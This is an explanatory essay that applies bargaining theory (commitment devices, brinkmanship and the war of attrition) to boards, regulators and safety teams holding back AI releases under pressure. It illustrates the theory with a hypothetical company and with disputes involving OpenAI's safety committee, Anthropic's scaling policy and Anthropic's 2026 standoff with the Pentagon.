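# When a safety-motivated decision body can hold out against threats

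## Safety decisions under threat: the parties and the basic ideas

A decision body is any group with a say over whether a risky activity goes ahead, such as a company board that can hold back a product, a regulator that can refuse a licence, or a safety team that can advise against a launch. When the body refuses, other people usually lose something, and they sometimes respond with a stakeholder threat, declaring that they will cause harm of their own unless the body gives way. Whether the body can then hold its position is a question about bargaining. Most of the relevant theory comes from economists and strategists who were thinking about wage disputes, house sales and nuclear crises.

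Suppose a company called Larkfield has an AI product ready to sell. Late tests reveal a fault that could injure people, and Larkfield's five directors vote to withhold the release until the engineers have fixed it, which may take six months. Larkfield has no revenue yet and depends on weekly payments from its investors. The investors tell the board that they will stop paying unless the product goes on sale by the end of the month. Without their money, Larkfield would use up $5 million of its reserves each week. The investors own most of the shares, which would lose about $3 million in value for each week of the dispute. If Larkfield failed, a business worth $500 million would be lost.

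The holding back, at least, has a real counterpart. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). But other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown at the time, and Larkfield's directors don't have that support.

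### What boards, regulators and safety teams can do

Boards have the most direct power. They can typically hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget, and forbid a release. OpenAI's arrangements are unusually well documented because the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed them before the company restructured in 2025. A nonprofit's board appoints the business's directors and can remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.

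Evidence on how this works in practice is limited. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported that testimony along with its doubts: the committee's members are part-time, they have no dedicated staff visible to outsiders, and every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The lack of pushback could mean that everyone respects the committee's power, or that the committee has never used it when doing so would seriously hurt the company.

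Regulators' powers vary more. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft, while much of the new law on advanced AI requires disclosure instead. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as the developer Anthropic noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI (2026) published one such framework in May to meet the Californian and European rules, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI now faces penalties in California if it violates its own framework. Governments also simply make requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

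A safety team inside a company can usually advise but not veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee oversees the result. Management can also reorganize the team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

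Different bodies face different threats. A board mostly has to fear losing money or people. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive. Companies tell regulators that they will move elsewhere or withdraw a product. The people a safety team advises can also cut its budget or fire its members. A government can threaten a company with the loss of contracts. In each case, much depends on the outside option, meaning what a party can fall back on during the dispute or if the relationship ends. For example, engineers who already have another job offer risk little by threatening to resign.

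### Being believed

Most of the vocabulary for such disputes comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, especially from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). The essay starts from the puzzle of how two sides settle when their interests don't determine the outcome. Larkfield and its investors could agree on a delay of one, three or six months, and both might prefer any of these to ruin. Each also knows that the other would sooner retreat than see the company fail. One side concedes when it comes to expect that the other won't.

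Some announcements that sound like threats are only forecasts. If Larkfield's investors could earn more elsewhere than in a company whose launch is half a year late, they will leave whatever the board thinks of them, and the directors should believe the announcement. The case is harder when leaving would cost the investors more than staying. They then have no reason to carry out the threat once it has failed, and everyone can see this, so the threat can work only if the board believes they would carry it out anyway.

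Schelling argues that people can convince an adversary they won't concede by making it true. For example, a buyer might value a house at $20,000 but want to pay only $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 won't work, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, and show it to the seller. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would now walk away from any price above $16,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling's general claim is that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". An arrangement that penalizes conceding or makes it impossible is called a commitment device.

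The trick works only under three conditions, which matter a good deal for boards. The seller has to know about the commitment and understand it. The outsider has to be out of the seller's reach, or the seller will offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. And the buyer has to act first. Schelling remarks that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat to which the sender is already committed. If Larkfield's directors adopted a rule against early release last year, and only some slow and distant body can change it, the rule might spare them the threat altogether. A rule that the same five directors can quickly repeal is like a bet with a friend, who would agree to cancel it. OpenAI's arrangement has features of both kinds of rule. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before any material change to the safety committee's authority, and neither party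 can end the memorandum alone, but the two boards that are supposed to check each other have nearly the same members.

Schelling also describes how negotiators can defend against a threat by having no authority to listen to it. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one may want to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. But if the other country's delegates are not authorised to consider other goods, the threat has to wait. The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions seems similar. On paper, it bars them from considering an investor's threat to the share price when they decide those questions.

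Those making the threat can also bind themselves. In one of Schelling's examples, union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see that the leaders couldn't accept less even if they wanted to. Larkfield's investors might do the equivalent by telling their own backers that they will withdraw their money unless the product ships this month. If the board has bound itself as well, the two commitments produce a breakdown that neither side wanted.

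Real commitments also vary in strength, since most promises can be broken by someone willing to accept a loss. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this loss formally. In the model, a player's ability to commit comes from what the player would lose by conceding, and depends on what the player has demanded. Bargainers who know each other well settle at once, though the model also has outcomes in which agreement comes late.

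### Steady costs and sudden disaster

Schelling distinguishes a threat to stop someone from starting something from a threat to make someone act, which he calls compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A driver who parks across a road only has to stay there, and the oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. Making the parked driver move is harder, because the person who wants the car moved usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the driver gives in. Larkfield's board is in the parked driver's position because it has already stopped the release. The investors have to compel the board to act, but their task is easier than most because they can punish it by withholding money.

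That punishment can take two forms. In the plain form, the investors stop paying, and each week of delay costs Larkfield $5 million and the investors $3 million. Everyone can see these losses in the accounts, and the dispute becomes a test of how long each side is willing to go on. The model for this is the war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something every day it lasts and the last to give up wins the prize.

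In the other form, nobody loses much from week to week, but something terrible may happen. Say the investors keep paying but quarrel with the board in public, and in any given week there is a 1 per cent chance that the quarrel alarms Larkfield's bank, which calls in its loan and brings the company down. Neither the board nor the investors would decide whether this happens. Schelling calls such pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance", and its advantage is that people can believe it. If one of two people in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe it. If that person starts rocking the boat, the other may well row, because the boat could tip over whether or not anyone means it to. Brinkmanship means putting pressure on the other side in a dispute by deliberately raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants or fully controls. Schelling pictures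 the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite every effort not to and drag down the other party, who is on the same rope. Talk alone does not raise the risk; somebody has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that the situation will stay under control.

Schelling noted that a 1 per cent weekly risk of disaster is "somewhat similar" to a steady weekly loss of 1 per cent of the disaster. For Larkfield, both average $5 million a week, which is 1 per cent of $500 million. But after ten weeks of steady losses, Larkfield has lost $50 million for certain, while after ten weeks of the risk, there is a chance of a little under 10 per cent that it no longer exists, and otherwise it has lost nothing. The directors also learn very little from surviving. Schelling compares a state that gets away with a risky move to someone who survives one round of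 Russian roulette and has no reason to think the next round any safer. A contest of steady losses ends when one side gives up, but a contest of risk can also end in a disaster that destroys what the sides were fighting over before either gives up. Models of such contests therefore examine each side's critical risk, the largest chance of disaster it will accept before it prefers to concede.

Real disputes mix the two. An investor who stops paying imposes a weekly cost and also makes the bank more likely to panic. Boards add some randomness of their own, because a group under pressure is not fully predictable. Schelling says that a decision a government makes quickly in a crisis may depend on who is present, and the same is surely true of a board deciding on a late-night call.

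### A safety motive cuts both ways

Caring about safety seems likely to help a decision body hold out against threats. The prize in a dispute is what a side gains by winning instead of conceding. For directors who think only of profit, the prize for holding back a faulty product is fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. Directors who also care about preventing injuries have more to win, so they should be willing to accept more weeks of delay. If the investors know this, they may decide the threat isn't worth making.

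But those directors also care about what happens after a collapse. Suppose Larkfield fails, and a rival with laxer standards buys the product and hires the engineers. The faulty version goes on sale anyway, and the people who objected to it no longer have any say. Directors who care about safety would then lose more than directors who care only about profit, because they would lose both the company and the safety they were trying to protect. The concern that made them stubborn therefore also gives them a reason to concede.

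Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of pressure. As long as the dispute only costs money and Larkfield will survive it, the safety motive mostly helps the board hold out. The motive starts to weaken the board's resolve when the company might not survive, and how much depends on a guess about the successor. A collapse would do less harm to safety if the rival would fix the fault or a regulator would stop the sale.

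Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own promises. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The pressure here comes from competition rather than a threat, but a board facing an ultimatum can reason in the same way.

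Someone who wants to concede for other reasons can use the argument equally well, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the change, one commenter complained that people had written at length without mentioning the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock-market listing. Karnofsky replied to critics of the change that he had always expected such commitments to work through regulation, and had discussed escape clauses in case other developers did not follow. That may well be true, but outsiders still have only his word for the motive.

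A threatener can also use the fear. Larkfield's investors need only mention the rival, without persuading the directors that money matters more than injuries. A rule like OpenAI's, which keeps stockholders' interests out of safety decisions, doesn't prevent this, because concern about a careless successor is part of concern for the mission.

### From the theory to actual disputes

Schelling meant these ideas to apply beyond war. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note on the 1960 book, Schelling lists strikes, blackmail and manoeuvres within a bureaucracy among its subjects, alongside threats of war. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's work on bargaining is too bound to microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War, and that it misrepresents the Cuban and Vietnamese cases Schelling used to illustrate it. This criticism is a good reason to use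 the theory as a list of things to look for in a dispute, and to rely on the historical record for how disputes turn out.

The 1956 essay acknowledges that, outside imaginary societies where a solemn oath binds everyone, the subject is mainly the empirical question of who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will notice. For safety decisions, the two main questions are what makes a decision body's refusal believable and who in fact concedes. Whether the refusal is believed does not settle who concedes. The investors might believe Larkfield's board and still not yield, because they have bound themselves not to or can wait. The board could also win without convincing anyone, because the investors were bluffing.

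## How long each side holds out: the war of attrition

If Larkfield's investors stop paying and the board still withholds the product, both sides lose money every day, and either can stop the losses by conceding. The standard model of such a dispute comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) wanted to explain how animals settle contests by display alone. The animal that displays longer wins, and both spend time and energy on the contest. Economists have since applied the model to strikes, lobbying, and two firms competing in a market too small for both.

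Maynard Smith asked how long an animal should keep displaying in a contest, and found that no fixed time is stable. If every animal displayed for exactly ten minutes, one that displayed for eleven would win every contest. A longer standard time doesn't help. Once the loss from displaying exceeds half the prize's value, contestants end up worse off on average, because each wins only half the time, and an animal that leaves at once does better. Random persistence is stable if each contestant has a small chance of giving up at each moment, and that chance stays the same throughout the contest. On average, the animals then lose as much by displaying as they gain from winning.

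Maynard Smith admitted that this looks odd, since animals that used up all their food fighting over food would starve. But the prize is only what a contestant gains by winning rather than losing. A bird that loses a territory can breed somewhere else, so its prize is the difference in value between the two places. Similarly, if a regulator would block Larkfield's faulty product anyway, the board's directors have less to gain from winning the dispute.

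### When both sides know the costs

New figures for Larkfield make the arithmetic easier. Suppose that winning is worth $60 million to the board, including the value the directors put on preventing injuries, and that each day of the dispute costs the board $3 million. For the investors, winning is worth $40 million and each day costs $4 million. Both sides know all four numbers. The board looks much stronger, because its prize would cover 20 days of dispute and the investors' prize would cover only 10.

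An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither side could improve on by changing its own. Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) derive one equilibrium in which both sides concede at random, as Maynard Smith's animals do. A side will leave its decision to chance only if conceding now and waiting a little longer are equally good. The board loses 3 by waiting another day and has some chance of winning 60, so the two options are equally good if the investors have a 5 per cent chance of conceding that day, since 5 per cent of 60 is 3. If the chance were higher, the board would certainly wait, and if it were lower, the board would concede immediately. The investors lose 4 by waiting another day and might win 40, so the options are equally good for them only if the board has a 10 per cent chance of conceding that day.

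Each side therefore concedes at a daily rate equal to the opponent's cost of delay divided by the opponent's prize:

- board's rate = investors' cost ÷ investors' prize = 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10
- investors' rate = board's cost ÷ board's prize = 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05

The board concedes at twice the investors' rate, so it wins only one dispute in three (0.05 ÷ 0.15), even though it has more at stake for every dollar it spends. The average dispute lasts 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 days. In that time the board spends 20, and its one-in-three chance of winning 60 is also worth 20, so on average it gains nothing. The investors also gain nothing on average, because they spend about 27 for a two-in-three chance of winning 40. About one dispute in twenty lasts more than 20 days. By day 20, the board has spent as much as its prize is worth, and the investors have spent twice the value of theirs.

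The board does badly because its prize affects the investors' behaviour and not its own. A board with a lot to gain will wait unless the investors are very unlikely to concede, so the investors must concede slowly to keep it indifferent between waiting and conceding. A stronger safety motive therefore makes the board lose more often in this equilibrium. If the directors came to care so much more about injuries that their prize doubled to 120, the investors' concession rate would fall to 0.025 and the board would win only one time in five.

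Economists who use the model mostly distrust this result. In Levin's own example, a player with a prize of 5 beats a player with a prize of 10 two times in three. Levin finds this strange and suggests that the weaker player might more realistically drop out at once. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson had also found it troubling in 1989. The result is also fragile. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let the running payoffs fluctuate at random and gave the two players different payoffs for leaving. However small these changes were, only equilibria without randomization remained.

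In the simplest of the other equilibria, one side concedes immediately because it is certain that the other never will. If that side is the investors, the board wins without having to hold out, but it is equally an equilibrium for the board to be the one that concedes. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that there can also be a continuous range of equilibria in between, in which one side concedes at the very start with some probability and, if it doesn't, both go on to concede at the random rates. For instance, if the investors conceded at the start half the time, the board would win two disputes in three. Only one side can have such a chance of conceding at the start, because if both did, each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other conceded.

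So when everyone knows how much each side loses by holding out, the winner depends on expectations, not on those losses alone, and the expectations can rest on almost anything. Maynard Smith showed that animals could settle contests by a rule such as "the earlier arrival stays", even if arriving early gives no advantage in a long contest. The opposite rule would be equally stable once established. If everybody in a company expects the safety committee's refusals to stand, investors may never begin a contest they could have won, and the committee may give up just as quickly if everybody expects the investors to get their way.

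### When each side knows only its own costs

Larkfield's directors probably don't know how badly the investors need their money back, and the investors can only guess how much the directors care about injuries. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) analyses contests like this, where each side knows its own prize but only the range of possible prizes for the other side.

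How long a side holds out depends on its strength, which is the number of days of dispute before its losses equal the value of its prize. The board's strength is 20 and the investors' is 10. Suppose each side knows its own strength and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. If both sides follow the same rule for when to concede, weaker sides concede earlier. Each day without a concession, both sides therefore learn that their opponent is stronger than it might have been.

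Levin's notes show how to work out the holdout times. Consider a side with a strength of 10 that has outlasted every weaker opponent. The remaining possible opponents have strengths from 10 to 30, and one in twenty of them lies between 10 and 11. Beating an opponent is worth ten days' costs to this side, so a one-in-twenty chance of doing so is worth about half a day of waiting. For a side with a strength of 20, one in ten of the remaining opponents lies in the next step, and the chance is worth about two days. Adding up all these steps from zero gives the holdout time for a side of strength *v*:

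*T*(*v*) = 30 ln(30 ÷ (30 − *v*)) − *v*

| Strength (days of dispute the prize would pay for) | Holdout time (days) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 28.8 |

With the same prizes and costs as before, the investors would now concede after a little over two days, while the board would have held out for thirteen. This reverses the earlier perverse result. The investors can't see the board's prize, so how soon they concede can't depend on it. A larger prize therefore only makes the board more willing to wait, as does a lower daily cost. The safety motive helps in this version, as one would expect in a dispute that costs only money.

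A side with a strength of 25 is willing to spend more than its prize is worth. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the money already spent is gone whatever the side does next, and the chance of winning may still justify the cost of another day.

The dispute ends when the weaker side reaches its limit, so evenly matched disputes last longest. A side of strength 10 facing one of strength 20 concedes after about two days. If the same total were split evenly, with 15 on each side, the dispute would last nearly six days. A long dispute therefore suggests that neither side had a clear advantage. Consistent with this, Geraghty and Wiseman (2008) found in *Wage strikes in 1880s America* that one-sided strikes ended sooner.

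### Why there are many equilibria, and how stubborn players leave one

The table assumes that both sides follow the same rule, but the model so far doesn't require this. Nalebuff and Riley prove that the model with private information also has a continuous range of equilibria, and in most of them one side is aggressive and the other passive. Any visible difference between the two groups, such as age or colour in animals, can determine which side is aggressive. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) plots an example in which one player holds out nine times as long as an opponent who values the prize equally.

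Such lopsided behaviour sustains itself. If the board expects investors of every strength to give up quickly, it gains by waiting longer, and investors who expect a patient board are right to give up quickly. The condition that each side should concede at its own best moment determines how the two sides' holdout times rise with their strengths, except for one free constant that determines which side is the aggressive one. A fixed end to the contest would determine this constant, but the strongest players on both sides hold out for longer and longer without limit.

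If there is a small chance that either player will never yield, everyone who was ever going to concede does so by some finite time. Anyone still waiting after that must be facing an opponent who will never yield, so an ordinary player, who is willing to concede eventually, would have no reason to stay. That time must be the same for both sides, since otherwise an ordinary player on one side would be waiting for a concession that could no longer come. Working backwards from it leaves only one equilibrium. A player who never yields can still be rational. In the model that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published in 1986, two firms lose money while they share a market, but either might have costs so low that it makes a profit even while sharing, and such a firm has no reason ever to leave. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2013) later simplified this model for an experiment.

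Myatt narrowed the game to one equilibrium by adding a very small chance that a player must fight forever. In that equilibrium, the side everyone believes to be weaker almost always concedes at once, even when it is really the stronger one. A distant time limit has the same effect. If the chance of such players is larger, the weaker-looking side concedes quickly but not instantly, and real fighting happens mainly when the sides look nearly equal. Larkfield's board could therefore have a strength of 20 against the investors' 10 and still lose on the first day if people generally believed boards were weaker. Myatt points out that spending money to look strong would then be worthwhile.

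How strong a board looks seems to depend on the chance that it is extremely strong, more than on whether people think it is probably strong. A later paper, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025), compares the upper ends of what people believe about each side's strength and finds that uncertainty about a side tends to help that side. Directors known to be moderately worried about injuries might do worse than directors whose views are unknown, because a few of the latter might regard the fault as intolerable.

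### Offers to compromise

So far one side has taken the whole prize, but Larkfield's dispute is about a delay, which can be shortened as a compromise. Suppose that a delay of three months instead of six would give each side half of what it wants, worth 30 to the board and 20 to the investors. When both sides knew the costs and conceded at random, they gained nothing on average, so both should prefer the three months. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings in this contest would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. This would work even if the prize couldn't be split, and for Larkfield it would also be worth 30 and 20 on average.

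Private information makes it risky to propose a compromise. Suppose the board offers three months on the first day. A board of strength 25 has a good chance of winning outright, so it has less reason to give up half the prize than a board of strength 12, which will concede in a few days anyway. The investors may conclude that they are facing a weak board and wait for it to concede the rest. A strong board that wants to avoid a long fight runs the same risk, so it may make no offer.

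Maynard Smith argued that if a contestant truthfully reveals that it will stop before its losses equal the value of the prize, the opponent's best reply is to carry on until it wins. Claiming great persistence doesn't help either, because every contestant would claim to be ready to go on forever. Animals should therefore display at the same intensity until they leave. A 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with this prediction, finding no consistent difference between the eventual winner and loser until near the end. People in disputes often hide how close they are to giving up in the same way. During a coal strike near Pittsburgh in 1883, which Geraghty and Wiseman describe from newspaper reports, the owners professed not to care how long it lasted, while the miners insisted that everything was "going on swimmingly".

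Geraghty and Wiseman argue that strikes in that decade became all-or-nothing contests because the sides did not trust each other to keep agreements, had no impartial arbitrator, and had little money to divide. The first two reasons could easily apply to a safety dispute. Larkfield's directors would be foolish to accept three months if they expected the investors to threaten them again after one. An outside engineer whom both sides trusted could help by proposing a date, because the engineer's proposal would reveal nothing about how much longer the board could last. A rule requiring both sides to make an offer on a set day should help similarly.

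Some safety questions are hard to divide, though. If the engineers need the full six months to repair the fault, a three-month delay may give the board almost nothing, and the dispute is winner-take-all again. A release may be easier to divide by customer than by time. The Trump administration's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was a compromise of this type. Larkfield's board could let a few customers use the product under supervision, provided the fault wouldn't endanger them.

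### Laboratory tests

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante ran the most direct test of the version with private information. Their 190 participants each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round, two participants shared a market and each earned 100 points a second. If one left, the other earned 400. Each participant also had a private cost per second, which changed every round. After this cost, most lost points while they shared the market. Every second there was a 1 per cent chance that the round would end.

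The researchers analysed the last ten rounds, when participants had some experience, and left out rounds that ended too early for the prediction to apply. The participant with the higher cost left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the one with the lower cost in 18 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, the round ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost participant left first nearly every time. Exit times were also close to the model's predictions, with a median difference of zero. The participants probably arrived at these times by ordinary judgement rather than by solving differential equations.

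Oprea and colleagues also widened the range of costs in half the sessions, so more participants had costs low enough to profit without ever leaving. Participants in those sessions gave up sooner, as the theory implies they should when an opponent is more likely to be immovable. In another comparison, some participants saw the cost of staying as a direct loss, and others saw it as income they could have earned elsewhere. This made no detectable difference. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a board should hold out about as long when it is spending its reserves as when it is missing out on the same amount of revenue.

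Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found people somewhat less persistent. Their 282 participants, in 22 sessions, competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points, again with private costs per second. In most sessions they watched their costs rise on a screen and pressed a button to give up. People with higher costs gave up earlier, as the model predicts. But in the sessions the researchers compared most closely, participants held out about 18 per cent less time than predicted, and the two sides together spent about 21 per cent less than predicted. Neither playing more rounds nor changing partners after every round brought them closer to the prediction.

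Other participants had to fix their limit in advance, and the computer then worked out the result. Their limits were only about 8 per cent below the prediction, a gap that could be due to chance. With two players, the two procedures are equivalent in theory, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp could not explain why watching the clock seemed to matter. A dislike of risk would not explain it, because it should shorten holdout times under both procedures. A board may last longer if it sets its limit before the dispute begins, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error for the two groups overlap.

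The theory does worse when players know each other's costs. Both research teams cite a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, in which groups of three waited for somebody to volunteer for a costly task. In theory, one particular player should have volunteered immediately. That player volunteered only 41 per cent of the time, and groups waited much longer than predicted. So even when costs are public and the theory implies that one side should concede, people may not concede when predicted.

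All of these participants were playing for small sums of their own money. In Oprea, Wilson and Zillante's experiment the average payment was about $15. They also knew the exact range of costs they might face, and they couldn't talk to their opponents or do anything to raise the other side's costs. Larkfield's directors would have to agree among themselves on when to stop, and they would be spending mostly the company's money. That might make them more patient than the participants, unless the investors found a way for the dispute to harm the directors personally.

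## Threats of disaster, ultimatums and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

When a dispute threatens Larkfield with sudden ruin instead of a steady loss, the directors need to decide how large a chance of disaster to accept. They can no longer work out when to stop holding out by adding up daily losses.

### The most risk a side will accept

Let *W* be the value of winning to the board, *C* the value of conceding, and *D* the value of disaster. Suppose that if the board holds its position, disaster strikes with probability *p*, and otherwise the investors give way. Holding is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* on average, while conceding is worth *C* for certain. Holding is at least as good as conceding so long as

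*p* ≤ (*W* − *C*) ÷ (*W* − *D*)

The right-hand side is the board's critical risk, which is the prize from the earlier models divided by the difference between the best outcome and the worst. Daniel Ellsberg used the idea in lectures on blackmail in 1959, and the political scientist Robert Powell later used the same ratio to define a state's resolve.

With *W* = 100 and *C* = 40, the limit depends on what would follow a collapse:

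| What the board expects from a collapse | *D* | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its product disappear | 0 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 |
| A less careful rival takes over the work | −100 | 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3 |
| An outcome no worse than conceding | 40 | 60 ÷ 60 = 1 |

Fear of a careless successor halves the risk the board will accept. In the last row, the board thinks collapse is no worse than conceding, so it should hold out however likely collapse is. The board's decision depends on how much worse collapse would be than conceding. If the directors decide that an early release would injure so many people that conceding is worth −20 instead of 40, their critical risk rises from 0.3 back to 0.6, even though they still expect the rival to take over. So before conceding for fear of a rival, they should ask whether the rival would do anything that Larkfield itself wouldn't do after conceding.

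### Raising the risk step by step

The formula favors the board because it assumes that the investors give way whenever disaster doesn't strike. Powell's models of nuclear crises, which include *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), drop that assumption. Two states take turns choosing whether to back down or escalate, and escalating raises the chance that events get out of control. If they don't, the other state faces the same choice at a higher level of risk. Neither state knows how much risk the other will accept. If both knew, the less resolute state would back down at the start and there would be no crisis.

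Suppose Larkfield's board can escalate the dispute at a 10 per cent risk of ruin. If the company survives, either the investors give way or the board concedes. With *D* = 0, escalating is worthwhile if the investors have at least a 7 per cent chance of giving way. With *D* = −100, the value for a board that fears a careless rival, that chance must be at least 26 per cent. If the risk of ruin is 30 per cent, which is this second board's critical risk, it would have to be certain that the investors would yield. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the risk worth taking, and a board with real doubts about its opponent should stop well below it.

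Small steps can still add up to more risk than the board would have accepted all at once. A risk that the company has already survived no longer counts against going on, so a board that remained hopeful each time might reasonably take five such 10 per cent steps in a row, even though the chance of ruin over all five was 41 per cent before the first. Meanwhile, each refusal by the investors suggests that they are more determined than the board had hoped.

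Powell found that the more resolute side does not always win, since it may back down if it overestimates the other side's resolve. In a 2015 model, Powell let a state choose how much military force to use. More force makes the state more likely to prevail but raises the risk of catastrophe, so it may prefer a smaller threat. These results apply only loosely to boards, because a state in a nuclear crisis has no court to appeal to and its opponent can't usually replace its leaders during the crisis.

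### Deadlines, and threats that hurt both sides

Under an ultimatum, doing nothing counts as refusing, whereas in a war of attrition it keeps a side in the contest. After a refusal, the threatener must act or visibly back off. The deadline also leaves the threatened side less time to find new backers or go to court. In bargaining experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that many agreements came in the last few seconds, so a side that is refusing on the final day may still settle.

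For an ultimatum, *p* becomes the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. With *D* = 0, Larkfield's board should refuse unless it thinks the investors are more than 60 per cent likely to do so.

It is hard for the board to judge whether investors would carry out a threat that would hurt them as well. Once the board has refused, the investors would need a reason from outside this dispute to follow through, such as frightening the next board, saving face with their own backers, or anger. The board may therefore doubt the threat, and it may be wrong, because such reasons are difficult to see from outside. A threatener can also reduce the harm it would suffer from carrying out the threat, for example by arranging a replacement beforehand.

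### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic an ultimatum of this kind over its AI model, Claude. The decision body was the company's leadership, and the dispute was about two uses of a product already in service. The record is unusually full because the parties went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

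American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so letting Anthropic keep its limits would have meant breaking a general rule.

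Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

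Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the government can already buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it.

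The contradiction also gave Anthropic some reason to doubt the first threat. Claude was then the only advanced AI model used in the department's classified work. DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon’s threat to blacklist Anthropic* quoted an anonymous former senior defence official who expected exclusion to have bad consequences for the military, since the contractor Palantir would have to remove Claude from a major system. But Amodei promised to help the department move to another supplier, which made exclusion less disruptive. The promise weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but it may have helped the company later, because Lin treated it as evidence that Anthropic had not been trying to coerce anyone in the private talks.

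Conceding would also have hurt Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* that the company risked losing the trust of the engineers who had joined it for its promises about safety, so *C* was low in the formula. Spread over two years, the $200 million contract was worth $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Particle News gives for Anthropic in February. The designation was the serious threat, because it could drive away other customers.

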